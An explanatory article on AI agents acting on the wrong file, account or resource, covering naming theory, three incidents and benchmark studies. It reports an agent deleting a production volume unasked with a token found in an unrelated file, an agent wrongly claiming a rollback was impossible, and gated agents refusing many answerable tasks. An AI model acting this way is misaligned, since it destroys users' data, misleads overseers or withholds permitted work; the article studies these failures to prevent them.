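# When an AI agent means one file, account or web address and the system acts on another

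## How does a name written by an agent become a thing the system acts on?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a file editor, a shell, a browser or an email service. To call a tool, the model writes text that includes a name, such as a file path, a recipient or a web address. Other software then finds whatever the name stands for and acts on it. Usually this is the target the user had in mind. When it isn't, the result is a wrong-entity action, in which the agent does the right kind of thing (edits, sends, deletes) to the wrong target.

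The intended referent is the file, person, account or page that the user or agent has in mind. A resolver is software, such as a file system, the domain name system or a contact directory, that takes a name and finds a matching thing. The resolved target is the thing the resolver finds, which the system then reads or changes. Binding means attaching a name to one particular thing. An alias is one of several names for the same target. Most of these terms are much older than agents. Saltzer (1978), in *Naming and Binding of Objects*, a chapter on operating systems, defined "bind" and "resolve" in nearly these senses and used "synonym" for alias.

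### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to "update the launch notes", and the company keeps its documents in Google Drive.

The user's phrase isn't yet a name in any system. The user has one document in mind, but the drive may also hold last year's launch notes, a colleague's draft and the notes for a different product. An agent with no procedure for telling them apart just picks one. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) describes a more careful approach. For each thing the user mentions, the system gathers candidates by title, owner, recent activity or conversation history. If more than one is still plausible given the context, the mention is ambiguous and the agent should ask the user which one they meant.

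Next the agent has to give Drive the file's ID, not just its title. According to Google's *REST Resource*, the reference page for Drive files, an update needs this ID, which a program finds by listing files. One reason a title isn't enough is that a file's name "isn't necessarily unique within a folder". So the agent lists the files, reads the titles and copies one ID into its tool call. That ID identifies exactly one file, but the agent may have chosen the wrong one.

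The system then checks permissions. Drive records what the current user may do with each file, such as edit, rename or delete it. If the user may edit both this year's notes and last year's, an edit to either file passes the check, even if the user meant the other one. A human approval step can miss the same mistake, because someone who sees only the title "Launch notes" in a prompt cannot know which of two files with that title is about to change.

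Finally, Drive looks up the ID, finds the file and writes the new text. A shortcut in Drive works as an alias. It is a small file with its own ID, and its record holds the ID of another file, so a program has to distinguish the shortcut from the document it points to.

Every step in this chain can succeed and the system can still change the wrong document. Suresh Babu and Indukuri define this failure as a case where the agent chooses the correct tool (*t* = *t*\*) but acts on an entity other than the intended one (*ê* ≠ *e*\*). A test that checks only the tool choice and whether the arguments are valid counts this case as a success. When a request mentions several entities, as in "send Alex the launch notes", binding one of them incorrectly is enough to make the action wrong.

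### How systems look up four common names

The launch notes could also be a file on a Linux machine, a web page or an attachment for a colleague. The system looks up the name differently in each case, and different people can change which item it finds.

According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the system starts looking up a **file path** at the root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise at the current working directory of the program making the request. It then takes the path one component at a time, searching each directory for the next component. If it meets a symbolic link, an entry that redirects the lookup to another path, it follows the link. Programs can have different working directories and even different root directories, so the same path can lead two programs to different files. A missing final component isn't necessarily an error, because the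 program may be about to create it. An agent that slightly misremembers a path may therefore create a second set of launch notes and leave the real ones unchanged.

Anyone who can alter the directories along a path can change what the path refers to. They can rename a directory, replace an entry or mount another disk on one of the directories, all without changing the path itself.

To look up a **domain name**, a resolver asks a chain of name servers for the name's records. If the answer is an alias record, the lookup restarts with the name in that record, called the canonical name. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) lists several parties that can affect the result. The registry is, formally, whoever decides what data goes into a zone (a section of the name space). The registrant is the person or organisation for whom the registry holds the name. A DNS operator, which may be the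 registrant or a hired company, runs the servers. Some resolvers also change answers by policy, for instance to block malware sites, sometimes without informing the user.

Under an arrangement called split DNS, servers give people inside a company's network one answer and people outside it another when they look up the same domain name, so a supposedly unique name "has different meanings for different network users". Resolvers also keep old answers for a set period, so they may miss a change of address until that period ends.

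An **account identifier** is among the most stable names a system can use. In OpenID's sign-in standard, a sample record for one user contains the identifier 248289761001, the name Jane Doe, the username j.doe and an email address. A person would recognise her by any of the last three, but software should use the number, because only the issuer can change what it refers to. The standard forbids services to rely on the email address being unique. An early draft, *Messages*, explains that only the identifier is stable, because the issuer must keep it unique within its own system and never reassign it.

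The owner of a **display name** can change it at will. Slack tells developers not to identify people by display name, because it "may change at any time", and to use the user's ID together with the team's ID instead. Display names also do not have to be unique, according to Slack's *The one about usernames* (2017).

Usernames fall somewhere in between. On the code-hosting site GitHub, only one account can hold a username at a time, but anyone may claim it after its owner gives it up, according to GitHub's *Username changes*. GitHub redirects old links to the renamed owner's repositories (its term for project folders), but if the new holder creates a repository with the old name, the links lead to that project instead. GitHub's *Username reference* describes an exception for busy projects. If an account has a public repository with more than 100 clones, or more than 100 uses in GitHub's automation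 service, in the week before the rename, GitHub permanently retires the old combination of owner and repository name.

The names people naturally use in requests are mostly the weak ones. A user says "Jane" or "the launch notes", and rarely an identifier like 248289761001. When an agent handles the request, the model has to translate the name into an identifier.

### Four ways to end up at the wrong target

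**The agent chose the wrong thing.** It opened last year's launch notes, and every program after that worked correctly. This can happen without an attacker. Suresh Babu and Indukuri list the ordinary causes: people share names, documents have similar titles, old versions sit beside new ones, and customers have subsidiaries. An attacker could plausibly add to the confusion, because the agent chooses from whatever the search returns, and anyone who can share a document into the drive can supply another candidate.

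**Two programs can read the same name differently.** Atlassian recorded a minor case in the public bug tracker for its service desk software. The software could turn a Slack message into a support ticket and reply automatically, repeating any mention of a colleague. In one workspace, one user had the display name "portal" and another had "portal" as an internal username. Slack users mention each other by display name, but the automatic reply could tag the person with the matching internal username instead. Atlassian has since fixed the bug, which was accidental and involved no language model. An agent can run into the same problem if it writes a relative path that a safety check resolves from the project folder and the editor resolves from somewhere else. Each program follows its own rules. If an outsider can choose one of the names, they can in principle cause the mix-up deliberately.

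**Two names look alike.** The resolver can tell them apart because it compares character codes, and the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic lookalike have different codes. A human or model reading the names may mistake one for the other. Fraudsters have long used deliberate lookalikes, and Slack's display names, for example, allow a wide range of the world's characters. Similar names also arise innocently. For example, GitHub advises people whose preferred username is taken to try a number, a hyphen or an alternative spelling. Lookalikes do harm by causing wrong choices, but they need a different remedy from other wrong choices, because an agent can tell two identical-looking strings apart by comparing their character codes, not by knowing more about the launch.

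**The name or its target changed after the check.** The agent found the right notes and the system approved the edit, but someone moved the file and put another in its place before the edit was made. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for agents that operate a web browser. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the thing that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The agent is exposed when, between its looking and its acting, the page changes in a way that alters Bind(*a*, *s*). The action it planned then applies to a different thing.

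An agent can click the wrong thing by accident, as in an example from the home page of *Forbes*. The agent decides where to click, an advertisement loads late and covers part of that area, and the click opens the advertisement. An attacker who controls the page can cause the same error deliberately by timing such an update to fall while the agent is still thinking. This doesn't require breaking into the agent, the model or the browser.

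So all four can happen by accident. An attacker has the most direct control over lookalikes and over changes after the check, because each needs only the right to register a name or control of a page the agent visits, which outsiders often have.

### What is old here and what is new

In Saltzer's model, a name has meaning only in a context, which he defined as a partial mapping from names to objects, and the same name can lead to different objects in different contexts. One problem he described is that a system may supply the wrong context without anyone noticing, as when it looks up a program's file names in a "current working catalog" unrelated to that program. The relative path in the launch notes case is an example of this. He also described "unstable bindings", which change unpredictably between the time a name is defined and the time it is used. His glossary also includes the remedy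 that Drive and OpenID use, a unique identifier that a system gives to an object at its creation and never to any other object. In *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations*, Saltzer (1993) later extended the idea of binding from operating systems to networks.

His model starts with a name already inside a program, so it doesn't cover how an agent gets from a phrase like "the launch notes" to a name. Resolving a name in a given context follows rules that can be written down, as they are in the Linux manual, but no such rules turn a phrase into a name. The result depends on what the agent has read, what its search returned and how the model interprets both, and the same request may produce a different name on another day.

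Researchers have worked for years on entity linking, which matches mentions in a text to entries in a knowledge base. Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe their work as part of this research, but they say the setting differs because an agent makes the match in the middle of a task, has to decide whether to act, wait or ask, and may immediately send an email based on a wrong match.

The other novelty is that agents are slow, because they run a language model between looking at something and acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, timed an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in a simulated Slack workspace and found an average of 1.7 seconds between two tool calts where the second relied on the first. When they fused the two calls into one operation, so that the model didn't have to read the first result before making the second call, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds, which means the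 model caused nearly all of the delay. These figures are only a rough guide, because GPT-4o is now an old model and the setting was simple. Jiang and colleagues describe delays of seconds, and sometimes longer, for browser agents, which may reason over long contexts before each click.

Lilienthal and Hong argue that older defences against such gaps need changes to work for agents, because they assume fixed code that follows a known path, while an agent chooses its path as it runs. Research on this is at an early stage. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) sorted the field into categories and listed two papers, Lilienthal and Hong's and the browser study, under changes that happen between a check and the action that follows it.

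## What damage has acting on the wrong target done?

The public record is detailed enough to reconstruct three accidents with ordinary coding agents, none involving an attacker. In two, an agent destroyed a live database. In the third, a user lost a folder of test files. Both databases were restored within days, apparently because the hosting company still held data that its customer couldn't see.

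### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Terraform is a tool for managing cloud resources such as databases and servers. The user writes a configuration that describes what should exist, and Terraform keeps a state file that maps this configuration to the real resources. An instruction to destroy everything Terraform manages can therefore delete a database without naming it, because Terraform deletes every resource listed in the state file.

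Alexey Grigorev lost the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering, this way, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He wanted to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, do most of the work. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude advised him to keep the two apart. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began rebuilding it. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

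Grigorev asked Claude to work out which resources were new, using AWS's command-line tool, and to delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then told him it would switch from AWS's tool to Terraform's destroy command. It said that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let Claude run the command.

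The agent's description fitted both the duplicates and the production system, because Terraform had created the duplicates that evening and also managed production. The agent apparently meant the duplicates, but Terraform acted on everything in the state file now in place. That file listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted the database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers.

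The old state file accurately recorded production. If the newer file had still been in place, the same command would probably have removed about what Grigorev wanted gone. The setup mistake on the new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) traced the accident, explains only the duplicates. Production was in danger once the missing file came back. This mismatch most closely resembles a target that changes between the check and the action, though unusually the agent made the change itself. It also fits Saltzer's old worry about a system supplying the wrong context without anyone noticing.

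The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automated snapshots disappeared with it. Grigorev could see in AWS's event log that the nightly backup had run, but he couldn't open the backup. He paid for a higher tier of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that his console didn't show and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table came back with 1,943,200 rows, and Grigorev reports no permanent loss of course data. While he waited, he planned how to rescue the course in progress, but he had no other copy of the data for older courses.

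### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation software for rental businesses, mainly car rental firms. A day after the accident, its founder, Jer Crane, described it on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request containing the volume's ID. The volume, which held the production database, was deleted in nine seconds.

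Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the action was wrong as well as the target, though a deletion that affected only staging would have done much less damage.

The only direct evidence of what the agent took the ID to stand for is the explanation it wrote when Crane asked for one afterwards. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only and hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume ID. Railway's system makes such a mix-up possible. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment, and the delete operation applies to the volume. In a support thread, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, Railway's staff explain that a request to create a volume without naming an environment creates only "the volume concept". A user replies that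 the same request used to create an instance in every environment. So one ID may have covered both staging and production, and the agent may have assumed it covered only staging.

The agent may instead have picked the ID of a volume that only production used. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, doesn't settle the matter. It describes the target as a production volume and says Railway's environments are separated so that an action in one doesn't reach another. That counts somewhat against the shared ID, unless deleting a whole volume is an exception. The difference matters for prevention. Choosing more carefully would have helped if the agent picked the wrong ID from a list, but not if staging and production shared an ID, because then no choice would have limited the deletion to staging.

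The loss looked severe at first. Crane wrote that his newest usable backup was three months old. He restored from it, but on the Saturday morning people arrived to collect vehicles from his customers, who had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. The remaining damage was the outage and a weekend of manual work, much of which the recovery made unnecessary.

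Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and Railway's backup documentation does warn that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps separate offsite copies for disaster recovery. Both accounts fit what Crane saw that weekend, but only Abdelwahab's explains how the data could be recovered.

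### Gemini CLI, July 2025

The third accident was much smaller, and its cause is less certain. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It then issued commands to create the new folder next to the old one and move the files there. Gupta looked for the new folder but couldn't find it.

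WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's explanation. On his account, the command to create a folder called "anuraag_xyz project" failed and the agent didn't notice. When a file is moved to a destination that doesn't exist, Windows treats the last part of the destination as the file's new name. Windows therefore gave each file in turn the name the agent meant for the folder, and each file overwrote the one before, so only the last survived.

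The same move command can put a file in a folder or rename the file, depending on whether a folder with that name exists when the command runs. Linux also has this ambiguity for single files, but its standard command gives an error if the user tries to move several files to a destination that isn't a folder.

It is uncertain whether the ambiguity destroyed Gupta's files. He noted in his post that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. Several commenters in the Hacker News discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* doubted his explanation. One wrote that Windows stops with an error when a command tries to move many files onto one file name. Another pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the recorded output showed no such file. A third maintained that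 Windows would have created the missing folder, which contradicts the first. Some suspected the agent's own restrictions, because Gemini CLI was supposed to stay inside the project folder and the new folder lay outside it.

The record shows only that the agent carried on as if a folder existed, and that afterwards neither it nor Gupta could find the files. The agent's last messages described them as sent to "an unknown location", so they may still have been somewhere on the disk. Gupta reported no recovery. He had set up a separate folder for these experiments, so no live system was involved.

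A user's post on Cursor's forum, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes another mass overwrite, which happened after an agent wrote a renaming script for one command-line shell and a different shell ran it. That would be another case of two programs interpreting the same text differently, but the post gives too little detail to reconstruct what happened.

### How much of the harm came from the wrong target?

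In each accident the mistaken reference determined what the agent hit. Other weaknesses determined whether anything stopped it, and how hard the recovery was.

The most obvious safeguard missing at DataTalks.Club was a review of the planned changes. Terraform can list the changes it is about to make, and a list of deletions that included the course database would have been hard to misread. Grigorev had handed both planning and execution to the agent, and his timeline refers to a command with automatic approval. He blames himself for this, writing that it "removed the last safety layer". He also had no deletion protection on the database and had never fully tested a restore. With an independent backup, he could have recovered from the same mistake with some hours of rebuilding. He has since gone back to reading each plan and running destructive commands himself.

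The PocketOS accident had other contributing causes, and the people involved disagree about how much each one mattered. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". The Daily WTF, a site that dissects software failures, went through the process of creating a token and found that even the most restricted kind could do anything within one environment. So if PocketOS needed a token to change domains in production, that token could also have deleted production volumes. Narrower access would have helped if the token had been for staging, but Railway probably didn't offer a token limited to the job Crane had in mind.

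Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume in the dashboard, but deletions requested through the programming interface took effect at once. The company knew about this difference, which an employee explained to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread about a database lost on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both routes. If it had done so before the accident, Crane could have reversed the agent's deletion.

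Crane blamed the event on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) notes that he put more weight on these than on the model's decision. The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS, for leaving a token where an agent could find it and for relying on one company for both the live data and the recent backups. That seems fair, and it means better handling of names could have solved only part of the problem. A clear warning that the volume was production might have stopped the agent, but the agent had no good reason to be deleting volumes at all.

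The Gemini CLI case involved no broad credential, and no backup was lost with the data. Checking whether the folder existed before moving anything would have prevented the loss if Gupta's explanation is right, and would still have shown the agent that something had failed if it's wrong.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

These accounts come mostly from the people affected, who have their own interests. Crane was angry at two suppliers and had already contacted lawyers when he wrote. Abdelwahab's post is partly an advertisement for Railway's tools for agents. The details Crane and Abdelwahab agree on, such as the token and the immediate deletion, are fairly reliable. Grigorev's account is the most convincing of the three because he is specific, gives times and puts most of the blame on himself.

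People who report damage in good faith can still be wrong about its cause. A Railway customer, siriuswitje (2026), reported that an AI agent had replaced a data volume. After the service had been down for a week, Railway's staff replied that all 433 megabytes were still on the volume and that an outage on 19 May had corrupted the database's log. It was reasonable to suspect the agent because it had been working there.

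An agent's explanation of its own actions is even weaker evidence. Crane presented the text his agent produced as "the agent on the record, in writing". The Daily WTF objects that a language model asked to explain an action generates a plausible answer from the text in its context. That text includes the rules it was given, so the model can list the rules it broke without revealing why it broke them. Commenters in the Hacker News thread on Gemini CLI debated the same point. One thought it was still worth asking the model, since it can reread a long session quickly and may have access to output that the user never saw. Another suggested giving a model an invented session history and asking why it took those steps, predicting that it would justify things it never did.

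Both have a point. I think the session record is the evidence, and the model's explanation is at best a guide to it.

A message the agent wrote before acting is better evidence of what it intended than an explanation written afterward. Grigorev quotes the agent announcing the destroy command and its reason for choosing it, which at least shows what plan was on the screen when he let it continue. For PocketOS, the claim that the agent thought it was deleting a staging volume rests largely on an explanation written after the deletion.

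Agents can also be wrong about the damage they cause. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then told him that a rollback was impossible. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, he tried the rollback and it worked.

Public incident databases add less confirmation than their number suggests. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats the overwriting explanation, qualified with "reportedly" and "allegedly". The only news report it lists, from WinBuzzer, relies on the analysis Gupta wrote with AI help, so all three publications repeat one uncertain explanation. The database also links to what it calls a purported record of the full session, which is more useful than another retelling. Its PocketOS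 entry, listed under *Jer Crane*, is also based on a single report.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor whose machine-written summaries also have problems. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's accident with an unrelated security flaw that could let an attacker steal data, so anyone counting entries would count the two problems as one incident. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

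These sources can't be used to estimate how often agents act on the wrong target, because nobody knows how many times agents have acted on the right one. The cases that reach the news are also unusual. People quickly notice a missing database, but an edit to last year's launch notes may go unnoticed for months, and the owner of the notes is unlikely to post about it. Estimating a rate requires a set of tasks whose correct targets are known in advance, which researchers have used in experiments.

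## How often do agents choose the wrong person, document or account?

In experiments, agents act on the wrong target in 0% to 100% of runs. The rate depends mostly on how clearly the request identifies one target and whether the agent can see that another possible target exists.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks to measure how often agents pick the right tool but the wrong entity. The tasks involve email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers, and each comes with a simulated office full of plausible wrong targets. Five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted every task with each of six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

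Four of the methods required the agent to act. In the simplest, the model went straight from the request to a tool call. Two others first shortened the list of tools, and the fourth gave the model a list of candidate entities. The agent never used the wrong tool, but with these methods it acted on the wrong entity in 24.0 to 26.0% of runs. The rate was 26.0% both with and without the list of candidates.

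Error rates varied widely with the type of request. Agents made no errors on unambiguous requests, or when a document had several versions, customer accounts resembled each other or records were near-duplicates. They chose wrongly in 20% of runs when people or objects shared a name, and in 20% when one name appeared in several systems. The error rate was 90 to 100% for temporal references, where the right target depends on a date or on which occurrence of an event the user means. In a typical error, the agent moved an internal launch meeting when the user meant the launch event. The error rate was 92 to 100% on truly ambiguous requests, such as one to delete the old launch plan when several old plans exist.

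The published percentages imply that the set held eight temporal tasks and five truly ambiguous ones. With the simplest method, those 13 tasks produced 65 of the 78 wrong-entity actions. Without them, the rate would have been under 6%, so the overall rate of about a quarter mostly reflects how many hard cases the authors chose to include.

The results on those hard cases are also open to question. On the truly ambiguous tasks, the agent had to pick a target and the authors counted any pick as wrong, so the error rate was bound to be near 100%. Five models from three companies missed every temporal task, which may mean that the requests described the intended event less clearly than the authors thought.

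### A gate between choosing and acting

The other two methods let the agent choose not to act. Both use what Suresh Babu and Indukuri call an entity-aware action gate, which checks the target after the agent picks a tool but before the tool runs. Suppose a user says "email Alex about the launch", and the company employs Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success.

1. The gate looks up what the tool needs. An email needs a recipient, while a thread and attachments are optional.
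2. It gathers everyone "Alex" could plausibly mean from contacts, recent threads and calendar invitations. This search is deliberately broad, so that it doesn't drop the right person too early.
3. It gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 for how well they fit the request.
4. It applies two tests. The best score must be above a minimum, τ, and its lead over the second-best score must be above a margin, δ.
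5. If both tests pass, the email goes out. Otherwise the agent asks a question that names the candidates, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success.

Here is how three versions of the request would fare with an invented minimum of 0.7 and an invented margin of 0.2.

| Situation | Chen | Kumar | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Chen has worked on the launch | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Email goes to Chen |
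| Kumar also wrote in the launch thread last week | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 | Agent asks |
| Chen left the launch team months ago | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Agent asks |

The third row shows why the gate needs a minimum as well as a margin. Chen is a much better match than Kumar but still a poor one, and the user may mean an Alex who isn't in the directory.

In the experiment, the researchers prompted the models to compare the candidates and hold back if unsure, without using numerical scores or thresholds. They describe the scores as an abstract version of that rule. The results therefore show what happens when a model follows careful instructions, but not how well any particular threshold would work. The stricter of the two gated methods also required the agent to record its evidence for each choice, such as an email address or a document's owner.

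### What the gate gave up

With both gated methods, wrong-entity actions fell to zero, but task success also fell, from 74.0% with the simplest method to 31.7% with the ordinary gate and 26.0% with the stricter one.

The ordinary gate stopped the agent from acting in 205 of its 300 runs. Only 25 of those (8.3% of all runs) were on truly ambiguous tasks, where the agent should have asked. In the other 180 (60% of all runs), the authors had marked a single correct answer. Some of that caution was worthwhile, because the simplest method got 53 of the answerable runs wrong. But that method also got 222 runs right, compared with 95 for the gate, so the gate must have stopped at least 127 correct actions.

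Suresh Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report an over-clarification rate of 0% and suggest that the gate need not add friction to clear requests. But that rate counts only questions on tasks they had labelled unambiguous. It leaves out, for example, an unnecessary question about which of two versions of a document to use when the request already makes that clear. The simplest method made no mistakes on tasks like that. By my calculation, at least 75 of the gate's 180 unneeded deferrals were on kinds of task where the ungated agent never chose wrongly.

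The authors acknowledge that the comparison is also uneven because the ungated methods weren't allowed to ask questions. An agent that could ask whenever it saw fit might avoid many of the errors with fewer drawbacks, but the experiment didn't include one. The gated agent could ask questions, but nobody answered them. If a user had replied, it would presumably have finished many more tasks, though with a lot of interruptions.

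### What happens as the request gets vaguer

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 kinds of routine infrastructure job, such as deleting a stale code branch, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, keeping everything else the same. Some versions name the target exactly, while others use a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates. A program then compared the system before and after each run to see what had changed.

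When the instruction named a unique target, agents that acted chose the wrong one in 9.6% of runs, possibly because other parts of some instructions were still vague. With the vaguest targets, they chose wrongly in 75.1% of runs. Yet agents were only a little less likely to act when the target was unclear, acting in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets and 70.9% with clear ones. Higher stakes also made little difference, with agents acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, weren't the strongest available, and they ran with human approval switched off, so these rates reflect a harsh test rather than typical office use.

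A test that scores only the final result can miss that an agent guessed. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for a user, reviewed 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69, at least two items were still plausible when the agent chose one. The user's answer had already settled which item was meant in only three of the 78. Agents that guess this way could choose the wrong item in another run.

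### Do stronger models ask more often?

Until recently, a model's capability was a poor predictor of whether it would ask the user for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the infrastructure test by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2% of runs and acted in 83%. It had the highest rates of both correct, properly limited actions (36.8%) and wrong targets (31.8%), as one would expect of a capable model that guesses.

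The harness, the program that runs a model and connects it to its tools, also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues still attribute the tendency to ask mainly to the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *AM-Bench*, they report 20,160 runs with five models and four harnesses, in which requests for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. Both studies cover few systems, so I wouldn't put much weight on either conclusion.

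*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to hold back. Its 263 tasks are paired, with one version that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one where it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or never acts scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On pairs where the action was ambiguous, scores ranged from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on those pairs, but by only five or six pairs. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

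Part of the problem is that models can recognise an ambiguity without doing anything about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identified a question as ambiguous when told to judge it, yet overwhelmingly answered directly when given only the question. Telling models to ask for clarification doesn't reliably fix this. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

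The newest models do better when a second record matches the request. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search showed one reservation but gave a count of two. Across 36 earlier models, the agent went ahead in 54% of runs without settling which reservation the user meant, compared with 20% when the search listed both. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra opened the second reservation every time and never cancelled either one. When only one reservation matched, they went ahead in 96 to 100% of runs, which is much better than the gate's blanket caution.

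More reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it went from opening the second record in under 10% of runs to opening it in over 90%.

Strong models still ask few clarifying questions in other settings. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents with many kinds of user, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5% of cases, although users often left requirements unsaid. In ordinary use, Claude Code stops to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's report on a study by Anthropic. This comparison does not measure whether it asks at the right moments.

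### What a question costs

Agents often ask questions that don't get them the missing information. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 24% were about something the user had left out. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed several essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and let agents ask for them. On the database tasks, 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were relevant, and it recovered 61% of the missing facts. It solved 39.3% of those tasks, compared with 90.7% when it had all the facts from the start. GPT-5.3-Codex recovered only 14% of the missing facts and solved 5.3% of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, which improved both its questions and its success rate.

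Asking late can be worse than not asking. Gulati and colleagues gave agents missing information at set points in the work, without waiting for them to ask. When an agent didn't know which input to use, such as which data source, an early answer raised its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts from 33% to 46%. An answer 90% of the way through lowered that chance to 25%, apparently because the agent had already built on a wrong assumption. When agents could decide when to ask, the two models that did ask first did so, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through. A question about a deletion or an email only helps if the agent asks before acting.

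### Display names and account identifiers

The PocketOS accident showed that a valid identifier can point to the wrong target. When choosing an account, the agent usually starts with a person's name and has to find the matching identifier.

Zhao and colleagues tested how often agents choose the wrong account in tau-bench, a simulated shop where an agent serves customers and can look them up by name and zip code. The lookup returns only the first match. No two customers in the original data share both details, so they added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. When the lookup returned the added customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40, although neither had made an error when a search reported two matches.

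The agent could not have discovered the second customer by reading the result more carefully. Zhao and colleagues prove a simple version of this point. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, it must be equally likely to act without asking in both cases. It could ask every time, but then it would also bother customers whose names are unique.

When the researchers changed the lookup to return both matches, the two new models made no wrong changes in 80 conversations. But Opus 5.5 completed only 2 of its 40 tasks and GPT-6.1 sol only 9, mainly because they asked for an email address that the simulated customer didn't have. The earlier models were less strict and completed more tasks, but they showed the customer some of the other person's data in 39% of conversations.

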